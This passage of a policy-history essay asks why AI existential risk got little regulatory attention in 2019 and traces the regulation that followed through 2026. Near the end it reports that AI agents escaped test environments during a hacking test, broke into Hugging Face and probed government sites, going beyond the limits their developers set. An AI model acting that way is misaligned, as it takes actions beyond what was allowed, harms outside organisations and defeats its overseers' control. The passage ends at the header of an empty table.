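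Ochigame also criticised an AI ethics fund that MIT and Harvard ran together. The fund raised $26 million (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and an organisation founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group each gave $10 million. Yet about a quarter of the fund's 39 grantees linked their work to specific changes in policy or practice, including a Massachusetts ban on face surveillance and a New York City law on police surveillance. If the fund was meant to prevent restrictive laws, it did so badly. However, the evaluation relies on the grantees' own claims, and the foundation that managed the money commissioned it. The donors were also individuals and foundations, so their willingness to fund this work shows little about what Google or Microsoft would fund.

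In Green's account of the argument that followed, some readers thought Ochigame had overlooked the many scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harm. Safiya Noble, known for her work on racism in search engines, endorsed the article, while the scholars Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin distinguished critical work from "AI ethics". The two sides disagreed partly about whom the label covered. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, answers the broader charge and warns against trivialising moral philosophy just because companies have misused the word "ethics". Green accepts that ethics has value as a form of reasoning but thinks corporate funding gives some voices an advantage, even when it does not change any individual researcher's conclusions.

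Ochigame wanted limits on surveillance, imprisonment and weapons, and the article does not discuss extinction or AGI. Metzinger had already extended his charge of ethics washing to industry-funded university research that April, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). More recently, critics have extended the charge to talk of safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, includes "safety" among the words that companies use selectively while product plans drive their decisions.

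### Opposition to law and indifference to extinction

The firms' conduct supports a narrower version of Ochigame's claim. They resisted bans and broad liability but accepted some binding rules, especially those that let them keep selling. Google held this preference for AI in general, so it would probably have opposed a strict licensing law whatever danger the law addressed.

Facial recognition helps show that indifference to existential risk was a separate matter. Smith's case for a facial recognition law followed the reasoning of the two-firm example, and Microsoft could have made the same case about AGI. But its own staff, civil rights groups and city councils were already objecting to a facial recognition product on sale, which gave it a reason to call for a law, while nobody was putting similar pressure on it over AGI.

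OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team took existential risk from AI seriously and relied on research, private agreements and their own restraint. No legislature proposed a binding rule on AGI in 2019, so it is unknown how any of these companies would have responded to one.

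## Why people worried about catastrophe rarely asked for regulation in 2019

Hardly anyone asked legislators to regulate AGI in 2019. The people who feared extinction were few and had little money, and many of them thought a law passed too early would do harm. They did not oppose binding rules in general, and Russell and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, but AGI had no comparable campaign. Perry and Uuk describe how the weapons campaigners warned about "armed quadcopters" to little effect until they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film.

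### The people and the money

The estimate that all spending on AI risk was $9 million to $20 million a year was out of date by 2019 because it came from 2017 and 2018 sources. The lower figure comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which leaves out mainstream computer science because its relevance is hard to judge. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the effective altruism movement, later estimated that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. AI startups were raising about 1,100 times as much. The field's budget was still smaller than the amount the four large technology companies spent on lobbying in Washington.

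The number of people working on AI safety is just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that it was fewer than 100. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 400 full-time equivalents for 2022, a quarter of them in non-technical work such as policy, and about 1,100 for 2025. The 2019 figure was probably between 100 and 400. If a quarter of those people did non-technical work, as in 2022, there were between 25 and 100 of them worldwide. By comparison, about 8,500 people attended a single machine learning conference in 2018, according to the forum thread *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018*.

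These counts may be too narrow. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post by technicalities, estimated that academics in neighbouring fields contributed at least as much as effective altruists did, to within an order of magnitude, though with little confidence in the exact numbers. A wider count adds researchers, but few of them would have asked a government for a law on AGI.

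Donors also had more guidance on research than on politics. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2019) reviewed what the safety organisations had produced that year to help donors choose between them, and compared this task to a securities analyst's. An organisation that spent the year lobbying would have had little output for such a review to assess.

### A funder that feared early regulation

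The field's largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Jason Matheny, the member of the National Security Commission who had written about human extinction, became its director. The field was small enough that this one grant founded what Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* called the country's largest center on AI and policy.

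Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that national security officials often mistook technological superiority for security, although a lead over rivals does not prevent accidents. It expected demands for government action to grow and wanted officials to have good advice by then. One risk it listed was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to regulation, which "could be premature and might be harmful at this time".

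According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, in 2016 the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But it saw few obvious ways to reduce the danger, and it did not know whether some policies would help or hurt. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

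Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published shortly after the 2020 US election, includes a calculation that shows why this doubt mattered so much. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. With a 40% chance of harm, its expected value would be zero.

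This is a good reason not to pay for a campaign for AGI licences, since nobody knew what a licence should require. It is a weaker reason not to ask for a duty to report accidents or very large training runs in confidence. Such a duty would probably not have driven laboratories abroad, and it would have produced some of the knowledge the foundation lacked.

The foundation classed only one of its 2019 grants, the one to CSET, as almost entirely for AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions around AI. It made three such grants in 2018 and fourteen in 2020. It attributes these changes to staff time and to the opportunities it happened to find.

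Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing policy goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI was safer. He advised spending years building credibility in government or industry, to be ready for an "AI crunch time" that he thought most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060.

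If everyone in a small field prepares to be influential later, nobody is left to ask for anything now. The range he gave also began only six years after 2019, which left little time to draft a law, find sponsors and pass it.

Financial and career ties to AI laboratories may also have discouraged calls for regulation. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and one of the foundation's leaders joined OpenAI's board. People who hoped to influence laboratories from inside had a reason not to call for laws restricting them. But the foundation was equally unsure about policies the laboratories would have liked, such as speeding up AI development, so its stated reason for restraint is believable.

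### How an issue reaches the political agenda

Even a united field would have struggled to get governments to listen. To explain why, Perry and Uuk use the multiple streams framework, political scientist John Kingdon's 1980s theory of how governments choose what to work on. In this theory, problems, politics and policy proposals develop separately, as three "streams". A law becomes possible during a "policy window", a short period when all three are favourable and somebody, known as a policy entrepreneur, brings them together. The last column of the table applies the theory to AGI in 2019.

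| Stream | What has to be in place | AGI in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An event or statistic that makes people find the situation intolerable | No accident, and typical forecasts decades away |
| Politics | A favourable public mood, organised supporters and a receptive government | No mass movement, and a White House wary of slowing American firms |
| Policy | A proposal that is workable, affordable and acceptable to the public | Many ideas, few of them in a form that a legislature could pass |

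A "focusing event" is an event that draws attention to a problem. Perry and Uuk's example is the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, which drew attention to American gun law. Elaine Herzberg's death had a similar effect on Arizona's treatment of Uber. AGI did not exist yet, so it could not cause an accident, and impressive results in AI drew more attention to the technology's power than to its danger. Perry and Uuk describe the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a "Sputnik moment", especially in China.

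Opportunities to pass a law are also temporary. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority in his 1992 campaign, but the chance was gone once his bill failed. Advocates of an AGI law could take this as a warning not to try before they had support, or as a reason to have a draft ready.

The theory also assumes that officials cannot learn what kind of problem they face just by getting more information. Knowing how AIDS spreads, for example, does not settle whether it is a matter of health, education or morals. Officials in 2019 could treat AI as a question of industry, defence or civil rights, and most national strategies treated it as a question of industry. Somebody had to persuade them that it was also a question of survival, and Perry and Uuk accept that facts alone would not be enough. They expected advocates to need symbols, careful framing and "salami tactics", asking for agreement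 in small steps so that each seems to carry little risk.

The kind of policy affects who gets involved in the debate over it. Perry and Uuk contrast a basic income, which moves money between social classes and would divide the whole country, with AI safety standards, which would mostly concern regulators, experts and business. In a debate over safety standards, large firms had staff and lobbyists, while the AI safety field had at most about 100 people worldwide working on policy and related matters.

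The framework is more useful for explaining why an issue failed than for predicting when one will succeed. Perry and Uuk concede that scholars dispute the value of dividing policymaking into separate stages. They also leave out international policy, the level at which governments would have had to agree a treaty on AGI.

### The fear of raising the alarm

Publicity could have backfired. Perry and Uuk considered using a list of past AI failures to draw attention to the risk, but worried that it might stigmatise the technology too soon and lead to ineffective laws. They also feared that a new government would undo its predecessor's work, which is more likely once an issue is associated with one party.

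People worried about catastrophe also feared politicised scepticism. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used this term in 2018 for doubts that people raise to protect an interest rather than because they have examined the argument. Perry and Uuk thought that some AI companies and academics were already attacking the idea of superintelligence in this way, and compared the likely damage to the tobacco industry's effect on cancer research. They name no company and give no example, so the passage is better evidence of what the field feared than of what firms were doing.

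Baum had also argued in 2017 that the success of rules for AI could depend on whether researchers wanted to build beneficial systems. On this view, a law that most researchers resented might achieve little, and persuading them had to come early. Most researchers in the 2016 survey thought Russell's problem was real but could wait, so a demand for legal limits might have lost their sympathy.

Warnings about AI's power could also start a race to build it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if nobody was yet racing, because the description could lead people to cut corners on safety. To convince a government that AGI could escape everyone's control, advocates first had to convince it that AGI would be extremely powerful. A government that accepted the power but not the danger would want to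 build AGI before its rivals did.

Perry and Uuk suggested that people worried about extinction could work on near-term problems first to gain access to officials, then use that access to address existential risk. The Cambridge researchers who advised the EU's expert group focused on misuse within five years and did not defend the group's passage on the long term. They may have reasoned similarly, though they did not say so. The drawback of this approach is that officials who hear only about near-term problems can reasonably conclude that these are what their advisers care about.

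### The quarrel over priorities

Campaigners on near-term harms asked for laws much more readily. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published its *AI Now 2019 Report* that December. Its first recommendation was a ban on making decisions such as hiring with software that supposedly reads people's emotions. The institute also wanted governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until rules were in place, states to pass biometric privacy laws, and companies to disclose the climate impact of their AI. None of the report's twelve recommendations was about AGI.

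Some of them would still have helped reduce existential risk. The institute wanted technology workers to have the right to know what they were building and to contest harmful uses of it. This right would have protected an engineer at an AGI laboratory as well as one at a surveillance company. The two camps could have asked for it together, but they usually worked separately and often disagreed in public about which dangers deserved attention.

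Several researchers tried to end the dispute. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published in January 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two sets of concerns were connected, because early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. For example, a regulator set up to check for bias might later be the only body with the staff to inspect more dangerous AI.

In 2018 Baum had proposed a reconciliation between the camps he called "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society. Members of the second group could promote better norms, technical research and policy for all AI, whether they worried about the near term or the long term. In practice, he thought, they would often do best to emphasise near-term AI, because policymakers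 were more interested in it. This was a reasonable compromise, but it gave people who feared extinction another reason to talk about near-term AI instead.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate questions: how capable the AI has to be, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are.

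| Concern | AI it requires | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing | Now | Well documented | Many people unfairly lose jobs |
| Surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent | Existing or close to it | Over decades | Disputed | Existential catastrophe |
| AGI that resists being switched off | Far beyond that of 2019 | Unknown | Disputed | Existential catastrophe |

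The surveillance example involves near-term technology with long-term effects. A ban on facial recognition could therefore appeal to both camps, and an official who dismissed every "long-term" concern as science fiction would have overlooked it.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the AI safety field often claim that concern about extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch made this case in 2025 in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how some philosophers weigh them. Even a 1% chance of extinction, they argue, outweighs any present injustice once it is multiplied by an almost endless number of future people. They also think the subject suits AI companies, which can fund research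 on superintelligence and appear responsible without changing anything they sell.

Their objection to the arithmetic has some merit, since the 1% is a guess, not an observed frequency. But concern about extinction does not depend on counting future people. AI research came out ahead of safer roads in the earlier comparison even when the government counted only people alive in 2061.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), without appealing to future generations, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the human species. The median AI researcher in 2016 gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and an estimate ten thousand times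 lower would still be above Price's limit. A legislature could use his principle to decide which dangers deserve attention, but not which laws to pass.

The best direct test of whether this crowding out happens looked at public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

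The experiments measured what people said soon after reading some headlines, so they could not measure how ministers divide their time or how foundations divide their budgets. Time and money have firmer limits than a person's capacity to worry.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the effect in politics and business. They split the claim into four parts, one of which is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, and found little evidence for any of them. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the critics would predict. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, money spent on removing bias from training data may do nothing against a machine that escapes control.

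These examples cannot show how many more rules on bias might have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, and Price was academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present harms. On balance, the evidence is against talk of extinction having a large effect on public concern, but a smaller effect on budgets and officials' time is still possible.

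The claim is hard to support for 2019, even if it is limited to budgets. The AI safety field spent about $40 million that year. Open Philanthropy gave more to global health and to scientific research than to AI, so if it had given less to AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to those causes than to work on biased software.

### Whether present harms crowded out extinction

The opposite effect is at least as plausible for 2019, and the EU's expert group is a fairly clear case of it. The group kept its concerns about existing uses of AI but reduced AGI to a footnote. Floridi, who reportedly opposed the long-term passage, thought such speculation distracted from real problems.

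Limited time could have had the same effect elsewhere. Officials told Nathan and Hyams in interviews that agencies followed the news, and Perry and Uuk describe the political agenda as a competition for decision-makers' time. Deepfakes and facial recognition were in the news, which gave them an advantage in that competition over a danger that could not be filmed.

Congress had no AGI bill before it while members debated algorithmic bias, so attention to near-term harms could not have displaced one. It also did not pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act, so it is hard to argue that work on bias used up its capacity to legislate.

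Industrial policy is more likely to have drawn officials' attention away from existential risk. The national strategies that PwC analysed offered almost as little to fairness campaigners as to people worried about AGI. AI Now's researchers and the people who feared extinction were both trying to interest governments that saw AI mainly as a source of growth.

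## 2020 to 2026: when attention came, and what it shows about 2019

Events after 2019 provide a rough test of the explanations for why existential risk from AI got little priority that year. One explanation is that officials neglected the risk because experts doubted it, in which case they should have acted once AI was plainly more capable. Another is that they were busy with harms they could see, in which case they should have waited for an accident. Most governments gave the danger little attention until 2023 and a great deal that year. The US government turned against regulation in 2025, and attention to existential risk returned in 2026.

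### GPT-3 and the British strategy of 2021

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In 2016, the White House had wanted officials to watch for signs such as a single system that handles many loosely defined tasks, but few politicians noticed GPT-3. Researchers hardly changed their forecasts either.

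Britain was an exception. In September 2021 its *National AI Strategy* said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning the risk from AI that pursues goals other than the ones people want. Boris Johnson, who had joked about terminators at the UN two years earlier, was still prime minister. Two of the ten actions in the strategy's governance chapter followed from this concern. The Office for AI would coordinate departments' work on assessing long-term risks, and officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and researchers to learn how to prevent catastrophes. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely, as weeatquince had wanted in 2019.

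In the same chapter, the government left regulation to existing regulators until a White Paper due in early 2022. It argued that most harms from AI were extensions of older problems, and that a financial or medical regulator could respond faster than a new regime covering every sector. This makes sense for a biased credit score, but AGI does not belong to any one sector. The government was considering whether to remove some rules, keep the current approach, or add principles that applied across sectors. Licensing the most powerful systems was not among the options. The White Paper came out in March 2023, more than a year late, and created no new legal duties.

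So a government could acknowledge the danger in writing, without an accident or much public pressure, and still not regulate it. If removing expert doubt, at least on paper, changed so little, that doubt can't fully explain why the risk got so little priority in 2019.

### 2023: ChatGPT, two public warnings and a summit

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could chat with an improved version of GPT-3. It reached an estimated 100 million people in about two months. Since 2020 the technology had changed less than the size of its audience. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

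By 2023, people who feared catastrophe were asking for much more than before. The Future of Life Institute's letter of 2015 had asked only for research. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It cited the OECD's non-binding 2019 principle against "unreasonable safety risk" as a legal precedent.

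The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. When the six months ended, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. ChatGPT did more to start that conversation, but the letter gave politicians a specific demand to accept or refuse.

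The second warning was one sentence long. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Nobody in the leadership of Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company, had signed.

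In 2019 an official who read the newspapers could see LeCun and Russell disagree and conclude that experts were evenly divided. That conclusion was harder to reach once Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, were on the other side. But the statement recommended no specific measures, so an executive could sign it without agreeing to be regulated.

Governments responded within months. In April 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, more than thirty times what weeatquince had thought would pay for all technical safety research in the world. On 30 October President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. Two days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened an international summit at Bletchley Park.

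In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control" but not extinction, and the participants promised only to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again. The week before, Sunak had accepted one half of the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to wait, saying that Britain would not rush to regulate because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

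Kamala Harris, the American vice president, was in London for the summit and gave a speech that tried to broaden what counted as an existential risk. If a faulty algorithm cost an old man his health insurance, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

By November 2023, tens of millions of people had tried a machine that seemed to understand them, and politicians no longer needed much imagination to picture a more powerful version. That month, 28 countries signed a text about AI catastrophe. No AI system had yet caused one, so visible harm cannot explain why they signed.

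### Whether the talk of extinction served the firms

Some critics thought the new attention was a mistake. The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied that the letter had ignored harms that particular companies were already responsible for, including exploiting workers and taking data without consent. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They thought drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

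Others charged that talk of extinction served the companies. One argument was that it advertised their products, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Another argument was that it helped the companies against competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt developers who give their models away. LeCun, whose employer gave its models away, accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of massive lobbying.

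OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gives the charge some support. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most capable models, though nobody had drafted a law to do so. In June *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its nearly finished AI Act by keeping general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category.

The charge is less plausible against Hinton, who said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Bengio, who was a university professor. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a 2024 California bill that applied only to the largest developers, whereas Ng's version implies that big companies would welcome strict rules. Since the bill spared small competitors, it could not have given the big firms the advantage Ng described. A simpler reading is that OpenAI wanted a reputation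 for responsibility and some say over the rules, and resisted the ones that would have burdened it most.

The charge that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business also does little to explain 2019. OpenAI was already warning about AGI then, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook hardly mentioned extinction. If such talk did help business, most of the industry didn't recognize this until 2023.

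### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The European Union was the first to turn the new concern into detailed law. The 2021 draft of its AI Act assigned duties by intended purpose, so the European Parliament wanted to add duties for the builders of general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Two promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

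Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, summarises the result. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A small company that adapts such a model to rank job applicants can now get information from the provider that it could not have demanded under the draft.

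The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3 needed. The preamble's list of risks includes models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

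The High-Level Expert Group had reduced a similar concern to a footnote in 2019. Five years later it was written into binding law, even though two large member states with AI companies to protect had objected and no serious accident had occurred. The difference was that general-purpose AI had by then become an ordinary product.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

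### California's veto and the turn against regulation

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued if a breach led to serious harm or an imminent threat of it. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it.

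Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. The EU's 2021 draft had followed the same reasoning, and the EU had just had to revise it. California also had more to lose than the EU, because it was home to most of the leading laboratories.

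The change was more abrupt in Washington, where Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and, according to the company, cost much less. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, part of the series begun at Bletchley, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement. That same month, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability.

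Opponents of regulation were also far better funded than in 2019. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others put over $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund to oppose strict AI laws. That was nearly twice what the four large technology companies had spent on all federal lobbying in 2019.

The industry also lost some political fights. The House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1 in July 2025. In September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. Tam reports in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, that since January 2026 the law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois will require annual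 independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut chose narrower rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, a subject that American officials had set aside in 2016.

California's two bills are useful to compare because they came only a year apart and involved the same governor and industry. More money was at stake in 2025, and the federal government was hostile to such laws, yet Newsom signed SB 53. The main difference is that SB 53 required much less. It dropped the outside audits and the compulsory shutdown switch, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. This supports the narrower form of Ochigame's argument, that companies can tolerate moderate rules but fight restrictive ones.

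### 2026: incidents, pauses and a voluntary accord

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It was no longer willing to be the firm that delays alone in the two-firm example. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). That is about ten times the total AI investment Perrault and colleagues counted for 2019, although the two figures measure different things.

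That summer several companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. In the best-known case, agents running on OpenAI's models were taking part in a hacking test in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody died, and people regained control. But the agents had pursued their task past the limits their developers set, which was a small case of the problem Russell had described in 2019.

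OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and paused again in September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Early in September, employees of AI companies publicly warned that the technology could destroy humanity. NDTV (2026) reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

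In 2019, no large firm had asked for a common limit on AGI. By September 2026, both laboratories had seen their own systems break into other people's computer systems, which may have raised the share of the damage they expected to bear. A sceptic could answer that the leading companies lose least from a slower race.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. None of its terms is enforceable, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

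Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most expensive commercial models to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost a developer $20 million a day.

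As written, though, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

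### Europe's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

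The AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies replied, according to Arab48, and the recipients included Chinese companies. That is nearly one company for each member of the evaluation unit, although a panel of 60 scientists also advises the Commission. The panel's chairman, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns were connected.

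The summer's incidents exposed a gap that had been in the EU's AI Act since the 2021 draft. In October the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model gets out and affects the European market.

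Enforcement also depends on what companies know and choose to report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The EU acted quickly on an AI harm that was more visible and familiar than existential risk. Early in 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexual images of real people without their consent. The outrage led in less than a year to an EU ban on AI tools that produce such images, which applied from 2 December, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that offenders risk a fine of up to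 7% of turnover. That is more than twice the share that a laboratory risks over an advanced model.

Yet the same package of amendments postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. A government that cared only about harms to identifiable people would have delayed those powers and kept the duties on high-risk uses on schedule.

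### Predictions and outcomes

| Explanation of 2019 | What it predicts for later years | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
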